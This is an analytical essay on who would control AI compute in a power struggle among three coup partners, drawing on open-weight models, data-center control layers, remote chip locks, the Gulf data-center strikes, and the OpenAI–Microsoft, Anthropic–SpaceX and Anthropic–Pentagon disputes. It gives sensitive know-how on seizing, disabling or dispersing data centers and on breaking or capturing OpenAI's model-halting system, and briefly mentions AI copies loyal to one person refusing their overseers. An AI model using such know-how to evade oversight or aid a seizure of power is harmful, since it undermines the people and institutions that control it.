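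Amazon released the weights of a model called Ergo on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) tested it on programming tasks taken from its own businesses and kept out of the training data. Ergo completed 65 percent of them, fewer than Opus 5.5 (85 percent) but more than two closed models of the previous generation, GPT-5.5 (55 percent) and Claude Opus 4.8 (41 percent). Each task cost $1.41 on average, about 10 percent less than with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the next-best model with downloadable weights on that test. Someone who lost access to the group's model could therefore download one that is better at this kind of work than the best closed models of the previous generation.

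Ergo is also fairly small for what it can do. *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token. The active count is close to the 50 billion in the worked example, so the estimates of copies per chip roughly apply to Ergo too. Stored at half a byte each, its weights take up 550 gigabytes and fit in one server with eight H200 chips, whereas Kimi K3 needed two servers.

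The gap is much wider on long tasks. On Amazon's test of very long projects, Ergo completed 21 percent and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 completed 73 percent. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, Ergo was by contrast slightly ahead of Opus 5.5. A chief using Ergo might therefore keep up with the others on short jobs but struggle with the long projects that governing a country involves.

Ergo's speed depends on whose chips it runs on. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that it produces more than 400 tokens a second on Amazon's standard service and 2,200 with a new type of Amazon chip. Anyone can download the weights, but Amazon decides who uses those chips. Amazon designed the model to run well on its hardware, and Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that it was unclear how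 easily others could run it at first.

### The owner gets the same improvements

Efficiency gains increase what the owner can do as well. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, where more people can reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, where everyone gets more from the same investment. It takes both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to data. The 2023 paper's model covers the cost of training, but the same reasoning applies to running copies.

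Suppose a better method makes every chip ten times as productive. The chief can now run 20,000 to 200,000 copies and the owner 4.4 to 44 million. At the top of that range, the chief has enough copies to replace the million officials, so administration is now a threshold task for these two. But the owner still has 220 times as many copies. In a direct contest, such as attacking and defending the same network, the owner's tenfold gain offsets the chief's. Pilz and colleagues add that where people gain only by beating an opponent, a slight lead can bring a disproportionate reward. More efficient AI might therefore let the chief govern without the owner's machines well before it lets the chief win a fight against them.

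Tabarrok (2026) makes a similar point about companies in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. The newest closed models are better, and they are also cheaper to run at any given level of performance, so he thinks open models threaten the companies that own closed ones less than they seem to.

The reply fails when the owner has nothing useful to do with the additional copies. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which has been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so further progress hardly matters. As the leaders approach a performance ceiling like this, everyone else catches up. Administration and much of surveillance may reach such a ceiling. Research probably won't for a long time, so an owner could put millions of idle copies to work on it.

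The owner's larger number of copies may also offer little protection when attack is much easier than defense. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. Falling costs could let the chief threaten something similar. Where defense does work, the owner still needs time to build it before the chief catches up. A lead of four to ten months might be long enough to repair software but too short to develop and distribute a vaccine.

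Finally, the ratio stays the same only if both partners get the same improvements. If the company head's engineers discover a better method and keep it secret, 1,000 of their chips could do the work of several thousand elsewhere. Knowledge would then matter more than the compute view implies.

Other improvements favor the owner. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and changes that help at any scale contributed a factor of only about 2.6. A chief with a small cluster would miss most of the scale-dependent gains when training a model, though not when running one that somebody else had trained. Better hardware also favors an owner who can keep buying new chips over a chief limited to servers seized on the night of the coup. Epoch AI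 estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips also have better memory and connections.

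## Who controls a data center

The data-center owner's 220-to-1 lead over the security chief is based on chips that the owner owns but may not be able to use. Using them requires continuous electricity and cooling, a network to carry the results out, and trained people to look after the site. The owner may control few of these.

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to control than anything else that goes into AI because it is easy to detect and measure, its holder can keep others from using it, and very few companies supply it. By their figures, which date from about 2020 to 2023, Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-center GPUs, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90 percent of the most advanced chips produced to other firms' designs. Only the Dutch company ASML sold the machines that print the finest circuits.

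Sastry and colleagues were thinking of how regulators might use these properties to find out who is building powerful AI and to stop anything dangerous. A suspicious partner could use the same properties to decide where to send soldiers. Sastry and colleagues also list concentration of power among the risks of governing AI through compute.

### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google has the largest share, which Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts at about 25 percent of all the compute sold since 2022, three quarters of it on chips that Google designed.

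The companies that make the best-known models mostly rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and that both owned very few of them. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and also uses Colossus 1, a site that belongs to SpaceXAI. The invented owner's 220,000 chips would be only about an eighth of what OpenAI used, so a real company head would probably rent from several suppliers and could lose one of them without losing most of the running copies.

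A data center may also have several owners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that some sites belong jointly to a technology company and outside investors, and that others serve as collateral for loans. Epoch AI also thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading AI companies. A country with a large technology industry would therefore contain many chips that belong to none of the three partners.

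The biggest sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site, which Amazon built for Anthropic, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site at Abilene about 824. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 megawatts at one site in Wisconsin in 2028. Epoch AI finds these sites with satellite pictures and building permits, and often estimates their power from the visible cooling equipment. About 80 percent of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. A partner with a police force could certainly find what a research institute can find from outside. But Epoch AI says sites below 100 megawatts are much harder to find.

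Anyone who loses a data center will struggle to replace it quickly, because chips and, in some regions, electricity are scarce. Sastry and colleagues point out that chip factories can't expand fast, and AI servers have made memory chips scarce as well. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) reports that companies plan 48.5 gigawatts of data centers in PJM, the electricity market for 13 American states and Washington, D.C. That is about 30 percent of the region's peak demand in the summer of 2025. Some of those plans may be duplicates, since developers often apply to several utilities for a single building.

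### The layers of control

A running data center depends on people who control it in different ways. The speeds in this table are rough estimates based on how the equipment and institutions work.

| Layer | Usual holder | What the holder can do | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal title | Cloud company, investors, lenders | Lease or sell the site, evict a tenant | Weeks to years |
| Physical presence | Guards and technicians, or whoever has more armed people | Admit or exclude people, unplug machines | Minutes |
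| Administrator accounts | The operator's engineers, and the tenant's | Start, stop or redirect work, lock others out | Seconds to minutes |
| Electricity | Utility and grid operator, or the site's own plant | Stop everything once the backup runs out | Minutes to days |
| Cooling | Building engineers, sometimes a water company | Make the chips overheat and shut down | Minutes |
| Network links | Telecom companies | Cut users off from copies that are still running | Seconds |
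| Chip makers' software | Nvidia, Google and other designers | Withhold repairs and updates, or stop chips that have a remote lock | Months, or days with a lock |
| Spare parts | Manufacturers and distributors | Let the site wear out | Months |
| State orders | Ministries, courts, police | Tell any of the others what to do | Hours to months |

An engineer with the right password can stop a data center's machines at once, while an owner with a perfect legal claim to them may wait weeks for a judge. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central program, in use by November 2026, that the company built to stop its own research models. The program connects to every research job in which a model is running and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. A copy writing 50 tokens a second would produce about 1,750 more tokens in that time, perhaps three pages. Making the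 decision could take far longer if the people entitled to make it are quarreling.

OpenAI can do this on machines that mostly belong to others, so here the tenant can stop work faster than the landlord can. OpenAI also designed Control Room to stop output if Control Room fails. This is a sensible precaution against a dangerous model, but it also means that a saboteur can stop the research just by breaking Control Room, while somebody who wants to take over the research has to keep Control Room working and get into it.

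Government orders are slower because they work only through the people who control the other layers. Sofi shows how divided government authority can be in peacetime. In April 2026, President Trump declared grid equipment and large energy projects essential to national defense. Less than three months later, New York's governor halted construction of new very large data centers for a year. Federal regulators oversee the wholesale electricity market, the states largely oversee local distribution and retail prices, and no single body covers both. People who had just seized a country could ignore these boundaries, but they would still need the engineer in the grid's control room to carry out their orders.

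### Location checks and remote locks

A remote lock would let the chip maker, or a government that could give it orders, take control of a site much faster. The lock might require each chip to get a new license every 30 days, signed with a key that only the issuer has, and slow or stop the chip without one. Shorter licenses let the issuer cut somebody off sooner, but they also make it easier for a broken network link or a lost key to stop chips by accident.

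A location check is simpler. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical cable at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometers of the server. This can show that a chip bound for Texas hasn't ended up in Shanghai. It would do little for the three partners, because moving chips 20 kilometers across the capital would change the timing by only 0.2 milliseconds, less than the variation caused by ordinary network traffic.

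Sastry and colleagues presented remote enforcement as an idea in 2024. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed location checks in 2025. In August 2026, American lawmakers were still working to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

Governments have relied on ordinary rules for companies. A US order of October 2023 required firms to report the location and computing power of their large clusters, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from remotely using advanced chips in other countries. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) calls this long overdue. Such a rule can affect chips anywhere in the world if the company that runs them wants to stay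 on good terms with Washington, but it doesn't constrain a security chief who has already seized the data center.

### Stopping a site and capturing it

To capture a working data center, an attacker needs control of nearly all its layers at once, but the loss of any one of several layers will stop the site. Suppose the site needs six things to run, each controlled by different people, and a betrayer has an 80 percent chance of securing each one intact. If the chances are independent, the betrayer gets all six only 26 percent of the time. A saboteur with a 20 percent chance of breaking each one stops the site 74 percent of the time.

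The chances of controlling each layer wouldn't really be independent. Soldiers who hold the building may find that the technicians inside cooperate, which gives the betrayer several layers at once. Or one technician may raise the alarm, and the betrayer loses the accounts, the network and the electricity within an hour. Frightened people also operate equipment poorly. Someone working at gunpoint can load a damaged file or set a cooling pump wrongly, and the person holding the gun is unlikely to notice.

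How long the site stays down depends on which layer was disrupted. If an engineer stops the jobs and later changes sides, the jobs can restart in minutes. After a sudden power cut, the staff have to bring back the cooling and the servers in the right order, find the parts that failed and reload the weights, which might take hours or days. *AI Chip Owners* puts the time between delivery and operation of new servers at weeks or months, provided a supplier has chips to deliver. Large transformers can take more than a year to arrive because factories build them to order. If the building itself is destroyed, the site has to be built again. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, but their builders had friendly governments, plenty of money and willing suppliers, all of which a new junta might lack.

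A partner who means to govern afterwards has good reason to cut a network link or close some accounts instead of damaging the data center, but one who expects to lose has less reason to spare it.

### What the attacks in the Gulf did

Iran has supplied the first real evidence of what happens when a state bombs data centers. MSN's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reports that Iran sent swarms of drones at American data centers in the Gulf the day after the United States and Israel began their war on Iran in 2026. The drones damaged Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose Amazon because it supported the American military.

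Amazon said in early March that the strikes had damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that firefighting had caused water damage. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Bahrain region was still offline six months later. Amazon had concluded that it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of the three zones in its Emirates region. It was still replacing equipment and gave no date for finishing.

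Amazon normally protects its customers against the failure of a site by keeping several in each region, but CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* points out that this fails when an attack damages several at once. Most customers still resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Data survived wherever somebody had copied it, but the damaged sites' processing capacity was lost, and customers could carry on only because Amazon had machines elsewhere. If a similar attack hit a regime that was under sanctions and had only one big site, the regime could still have a copy of its weights on a drive, but it would have no machines to run them.

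The strikes were less informative about AI itself, since Amazon's Gulf sites did general cloud work for many kinds of customers. It is also unclear how much later attacks added. In July the Revolutionary Guards said that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain, but TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation, and Amazon's cloud region there was already offline. In April Iran had also threatened to annihilate Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt AI site in Abu Dhabi. By September OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease there, although officials had announced it as the first tenant. The attacks may be the reason, but OpenAI didn't comment.

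### Whether exposed data centers deter a bid for power

A year before the war, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had argued that this exposure could be useful. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they expect a state that gets far ahead in AI to be able to dominate the others, perhaps even to make their nuclear weapons useless. Its rivals know this and will try to stop it. They can spy on the leading project, sabotage it secretly, attack it openly with hacking tools and finally bomb it. Since every leading project is open to such attacks, a state that thinks ahead should expect a bid for dominance to fail and so not make one. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that the energy supply would be a target as well as the chips.

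The argument depends on data centers staying exposed. The paper gives reason to think they will, because building one underground would take three to five times as long. If a surface site takes two years, an underground one would take six to ten, and a state in a hurry would fall behind during construction.

This kind of deterrence works by denial, not by the threat of later punishment as nuclear deterrence does. The attacker therefore doesn't need to survive a first strike, and it doesn't matter whether the victim can tell who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this approach to American efforts to stop Iran from building a nuclear bomb.

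Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that any state could get far enough ahead, since the United States and China seem to be only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI able to do research by itself could turn a lead of months into a decisive one, which is possible but hardly established. Iskander Rehman and colleagues raise the harder problem that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose rivals destroy it, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still push the state towards safer methods and make it spend money on protection. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the threat would stop the project.

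This problem is less serious for the three partners than for states, because a partner who drops a plan to betray the others still has a third of a country, and going ahead could leave them with a data center that no longer works and two enemies.

Partners would have less time to respond than outside rivals. David Abecassis worries that the last stage of a bid for dominance might take only days or weeks, which would be too short for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most forecasts give months or years. A partner inside a ruling group could act against the others in one night, and they would have to stop the machines before they knew for certain what was happening.

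Acting on poor information is dangerous between states too. Rehman and colleagues fear that states could misjudge a rival's progress and attack prematurely, and Jason Ross Arnold adds that sudden advances could take everyone by surprise. Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers on the race itself and propose inspections and clearer warnings to reduce them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are less hopeful and think the arrangement is stable only while states can see and interfere with one another's projects. Security would have to be strong enough to keep criminals from stealing the model but weak enough to let rival governments interfere, and there is no obvious reason it would stay in that range. They rate the risk of war in such a world as high.

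Training a model is easy to spot because it takes many thousands of chips in one place. Running a model takes far fewer, and Sastry and colleagues say it is extremely difficult to detect which computers are running a single copy. The threat of sabotage may therefore restrain a partner who needs a large data center to train a new model or replace the civil service, but it can do little to restrain one who runs a copy on two servers in a basement.

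### Chips outside the landlord's control

All this suggests that whoever owns a data center controls what the AI in it does, though some owners don't exercise that control. Bresnick reports that at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model, and that American-owned data centers full of American chips rent out capacity for Chinese models. The US government would much prefer the world to use American models, but the data-center owners earn rent from the Chinese ones and have little reason to care whose model it is until somebody orders them to stop. They choose not to use their power to turn these customers away, but an owner who feared two partners in a seizure of power would use it.

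Owners also lose chips to theft. Wilkins (2026), in *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment*, cites an NBC investigation that put American losses from theft in transit at over $100 million between June and October 2026. In Georgia, a driver rammed an unmarked police car escorting a trailer, and $13 million worth of server equipment disappeared from the trailer. A $10 million rack disappeared on its way to Texas after someone tampered with the truck's GPS tracker.

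These robberies don't amount to much compute. If a chip and its share of the server cost about $40,000, then $100 million worth of stolen equipment would include at most 2,500 chips. That is more than the security chief's 1,000 but only about 1 percent of the owner's 220,000. The thieves also stole the equipment from a truck in transit, so they didn't have to disconnect it. Emptying a working site would take far longer, and the owner would notice.

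Stolen or seized chips are more useful when their holder spreads them out, because the owner could find and shut down some of them but would struggle to shut down all of them. Sixteen chips can run a copy of Kimi K3, and separate copies don't need to be near each other, so the chief could divide 1,000 chips among about 60 sites. Each site would draw about 20 kilowatts, as much as 16 average American homes, which an office building could supply without attracting attention. The arrangement would be inefficient, and it would require many more people the chief could trust.

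A partner could also try to stop depending on the electricity company. In March 2026 the big technology companies signed a White House pledge to build, bring or buy the power they need, and some sites already generate their own. Whether this makes a site independent depends mostly on its size. The chief's 1,000 chips would need about 1.5 megawatts including cooling. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so a 30,000-liter tanker load would last a little over three days. The owner's 220,000 chips would need about 66 tanker loads every day. Gas turbines with their own pipeline would be more practical, but a pipeline is as easy to cut as a power line.

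A data center's landlord has strong control over work that needs hundreds of thousands of running copies of a model, but little over work that a thousand chips can do. Even on the large jobs, the landlord is only one of several people who can stop the work.

### How the three partners divide the layers

The data-center owner has legal title to the site, the technicians and the spare parts. The company head has the model's administrator accounts, the engineers who understand it and, if the weights on the machines are encrypted, perhaps the keys. The security chief controls the roads and the guards at the gate, and has enough police to take over the utility's control room or the telephone exchange. Chip makers and foreign governments are outside the group. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that data centers may attract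 adversaries who want to harm a rival, and a new and unpopular regime would have many adversaries of this kind.

No partner can run the site alone with what they have at the start, but each can stop it. They differ in how long they can keep it stopped. If the chief's troops enter the building, the head's engineers can halt every job before the troops find the server hall. But if the chief already has a readable copy of the weights and persuades a few dozen technicians to help, the site might be working for the chief within days. The owner's technicians could stop the site for longer, perhaps weeks or months, by wrecking the cooling pumps on their way out. The owner would lose the use of the site for just as long if the coup against them failed.

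The owner can cut off the head's access to computing power by changing the administrator accounts, unless the head also rents from another data center owner. Even without technical knowledge, the chief can cut the electricity and stop the fuel trucks. The owner's site would then shut down within a few days at most, while the chief's own 1,000 chips kept running on a single tanker load of fuel.

Any of the three partners could try to gain the layers of control they lack. The owner might hire private guards, build a gas plant and recruit engineers who can run the model without the head's engineers. This would bring the owner close to sole control of the site, but it would take months, and guards and gas turbines are hard to hide from a partner who commands the police. The head could look for a second site, and the chief for technicians, much more quietly.

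## Disputes between those who make models and those who run them

Nobody has yet fought over an AI system during a coup. The closest evidence comes from three disputes between an organization that had made a model and one that had the machines that ran it: OpenAI's with Microsoft in November 2023, Anthropic's with the Pentagon in 2026, and a much milder one between Anthropic and SpaceX. These were all lawful organizations, and the people involved used job offers, contracts and lawsuits. We can learn from these disputes who was able to use or stop a model and which threats the other side took seriously, but not how the same people would behave in a coup, where no threat of a lawsuit would discourage one partner from cutting off another overnight.

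### Five days at OpenAI

On Friday, 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Tuesday night he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had fired him were leaving. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, many of which became public in early 2026. Musk's side chose the exhibits to support his case. Most of the messages from that weekend are between Altman and Microsoft executives, so they give a poor picture of the board's side.

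Microsoft had a lot of leverage over OpenAI going into the weekend. In 2019 it had invested $1 billion in return for a commercial license to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to supply its cloud computing. By 2023 it had committed about $13 billion. It could also block a merger or a change in OpenAI's structure, because these needed approval from the investors who had put in most of the money, and Microsoft had put in 85 percent. OpenAI also badly needed Microsoft's computers. Early in 2023 Altman told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that ChatGPT had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people.

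But Microsoft had no seat on the board, and the board did not consult it before firing Altman. Mira Murati, whom the directors had picked as interim chief executive, told Nadella about the firing 10 to 15 minutes before Altman learned of it.

That night OpenAI's president and its head of research resigned. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told the two ousted leaders they would leave too. On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had an idea. By that evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and were ready to file them when the state office opened on Monday. On Sunday night Nadella said publicly that Microsoft would hire Altman and key members of his team.

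Microsoft estimated that absorbing the team would cost about $25 billion, a figure Nadella later confirmed in a deposition. Most of this was presumably to replace shares that OpenAI had promised its employees, which would have been worth little if the company collapsed. Nadella also testified that hiring them was not what he wanted. He thought the worst outcome would be for all of them to join a competitor.

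On Tuesday Altman discussed possible directors with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. They turned down at least two people. GeekWire calls this something close to a shadow veto. That is slightly too strong, because Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined the board even though Smith thought it too risky to let him decide Altman's future.

### Whether weights, compute or people decided it

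Weights seem to have mattered least. Microsoft was already entitled to use OpenAI's models but was still prepared to spend about $25 billion on the people who had made them, nearly twice what it had committed to OpenAI over four years. This is hard to explain on the equal-copies view, since Microsoft already had the capability. But a license to existing models would have lost value as rivals released better ones, and Microsoft needed people to build the next version. The $25 billion is an imperfect measure of the staff's value because it reflects what OpenAI had promised them, but Microsoft could have refused to pay it.

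Compute mattered more, though nobody used it as a weapon. None of the messages GeekWire quotes from that weekend contains a threat to turn off OpenAI's machines. Microsoft may not have needed to make one, since everybody knew where the models ran. It also had good reasons not to: its contracts bound it to supply OpenAI, and its own products used the models. Microsoft's chips made the job offer worth taking, because researchers who leave an AI company can't do much without a data center, and Microsoft could offer them one on Monday morning.

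Amazon and Google could have made a similar offer, which worried Nadella. The staff were scarcer than the chips, because several companies had enough chips but only one group of people had built ChatGPT. The order of events also suggests that the staff decided the outcome, since the resignations and threats to resign began on Friday, a day before Microsoft had anything ready to offer. Within four days, the board had hardly anyone to run the company with, despite its full legal authority.

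The staff's loyalty was therefore a third source of leverage, besides weights and chips. Affection for Altman probably wasn't their only motive, because they also stood to lose a great deal of money if the company fell apart. Whatever their motives, they could act together, were hard to replace, and could work elsewhere.

In the three-partner case, the company head has this kind of leverage through the engineers, because the data-center owner can't copy their loyalty and the security chief can't seize it. The chief could lock the engineers up, but then nobody would fix the model. But the leverage belongs to the engineers themselves. OpenAI's employees took Altman's side against the people who were legally in charge, while engineers who discover that they are helping to seize a country might take nobody's side. They would also find it harder to leave for a competitor than OpenAI's employees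 did, since the security chief's police would be watching the roads, although they could still work slowly or badly.

### If AI had replaced the staff

If OpenAI's researchers had been copies of an AI model running on Microsoft's machines, they could not have resigned, and they would have owned no shares that anyone could offer to replace. On the Saturday morning after it fired Altman, the board could have had the same copies continue the same work under a new chief executive. Altman would still have had his good reputation and been able to call people, but he probably could not have returned.

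The board would then have depended entirely on Microsoft, which could have stopped both the product and the whole workforce by turning off the machines. Microsoft would not have needed to poach anybody. If its license covered the research model, it could have started a second staff from the same weights while the first kept working for OpenAI. In 2023, by contrast, both sides had to compete for human researchers, who can work for only one company at a time.

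So the compute view would have described this version of the crisis much better than the real one. It would be wrong only if Altman had trained the copies to obey him personally. They could then have refused to work for the board or Microsoft, much as the human staff threatened to, and neither could have won them over with a job offer. At most, the board or Microsoft could have replaced the copies with another model.

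### Anthropic's lease from SpaceX

The invented data-center owner has about as many chips as a real site, Colossus 1 in Memphis. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, which had more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and over 300 megawatts of power. SpaceX had acquired the site when it took over xAI, which built it to train its own model, Grok. Musk, who runs SpaceX, had spent two years calling Anthropic "Misanthropic".

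Two weeks later SpaceX disclosed the price in its stock-market listing papers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either company could leave on 90 days' notice. At the end of May, however, Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* quotes him as saying that SpaceX had asked for the short term. He promised not to cut Anthropic off abruptly, but warned that SpaceX might want the machines back if computing power became very scarce. The two descriptions may be compatible, because under SpaceX's final prospectus neither company could give notice for the first three months, and three months plus 90 days is about 180 days.

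The companies then changed the terms. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what SpaceX filed in June with what Anthropic filed on 26 October for its own listing.

| | SpaceX's filing, June 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | About 325,000 Nvidia GPUs at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 | More, with full delivery expected in December |
| Monthly price | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion at full delivery |
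| Total | About $44–46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End of term | May 2029 | During 2029 |
| First date for giving notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice period | 90 days, for either company | 90 days, for either company |
| Earliest possible end | Early November 2026 | Early April and late May 2027 |

Under the October terms, neither company could yet give notice in early December 2026, so SpaceX could not legally act on Musk's warning that it might need the machines back. Under the June terms, it could have had them back by November.

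### How much leverage the landlord has

A company that rents out computing power has leverage over a customer to the extent that ending the contract would hurt the customer more. SpaceX's lawyers told the US securities regulator in June that losing its contracts would hardly hurt SpaceX, because chips were so scarce that it could easily rent the capacity to someone else or use it for its own models. But the lawyers were arguing that SpaceX didn't have to publish the contracts. Because it would have had to publish them if its business depended substantially on them, the lawyers had a reason to play down how much the rent mattered.

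Later figures suggest that the rent is important to SpaceX. A single customer accounted for 19.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter and 34.5 percent, or about $5 billion, in the third. SpaceX did not name the customer, but Bloomberg reported that it was Anthropic. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter, about half of SpaceX's revenue if everything else stayed the same.

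Google, a second large tenant, pays SpaceX $920 million a month and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, according to Kowalski (2026), in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that the two tenants together now bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue.

SpaceX could also have had trouble using the machines itself. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centers. These problems are serious for training one large model across several sites but matter much less for serving customers.

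Anthropic has suppliers of computing power besides SpaceX. 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, says that Anthropic planned to spend at least $518 billion on AI infrastructure over ten years, some of it with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. SpaceX's share was then up to $84.5 billion, about a sixth. If Anthropic lost SpaceX, it could run far fewer copies of its models, but it would keep most of its suppliers.

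If SpaceX needed five months to find another tenant and Anthropic needed nine to find other chips, three months' notice would leave SpaceX without rent for two months, a loss of $6.2 billion at the full rate, and Anthropic short of chips for six. In a worse shortage, SpaceX might find a tenant within the notice period and lose no rent, while Anthropic's search would take even longer. If chips became plentiful, Anthropic could move out easily and leave SpaceX with empty halls. Having several suppliers therefore protects a tenant least when everyone is short of chips, which is when Musk said he might want his chips back.

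Anthropic and SpaceX accepted a longer minimum rental term in October, so Anthropic could rely on having the machines for longer and SpaceX could rely on the rent for longer. It's unclear which company asked for this.

The compute view needs some adjustment, because SpaceX had chips and its own model and still found it worthwhile to run somebody else's. Musk warned his engineers that renting out computing power might pay better than developing new AI. The same chips earned more with better weights. An owner in a ruling group wants power more than rent, but would face a similar choice if the company head kept the best model locked. The owner could remove the head's copies and run a weaker model on all 220,000 chips, or keep the head as a tenant.

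SpaceX could still physically switch the machines off today. The 90 days exist only in a contract, and they matter because a court would enforce them and other tenants would notice a breach. Without courts, the owner's need for the head's next model would have to deter it from switching the machines off early.

### Claude on the Pentagon's systems

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. From March 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used special versions named Claude Gov through the platforms of other companies, including the contractor Palantir, which offered Claude on Amazon's cloud. Anthropic's terms banned using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

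In January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts permit any lawful use. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk or to use a law on defense production to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic replied that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential. It refused to drop the two bans but offered to help the Department move to another supplier. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March the Department applied the label and ordered Claude removed from its systems within 180 days.

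One of the Department's reasons was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, and an under secretary wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Press reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Department before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

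In the lawsuits that followed, the judge found it undisputed that Anthropic's role ended when it handed the model to the Department or a main contractor (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). After that, Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" the model or read what the Department typed. Claude Gov included software that recorded how risky each request looked, but the software couldn't block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the record. Anthropic therefore had no technical way to enforce the two bans, which were promises in a contract.

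Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a parallel case, gives the same account. The account is more credible because the government, which had every reason to dispute it and at first talked of back doors, had largely dropped the point by August.

OpenAI can halt its research models on rented machines because its engineers have administrator accounts there. Anthropic's engineers had none on the Pentagon's.

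### What the developer could still do

In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to resolve the problem. The refusals came from how Anthropic had trained the model's weights, not from anyone interfering with the agency's computers.

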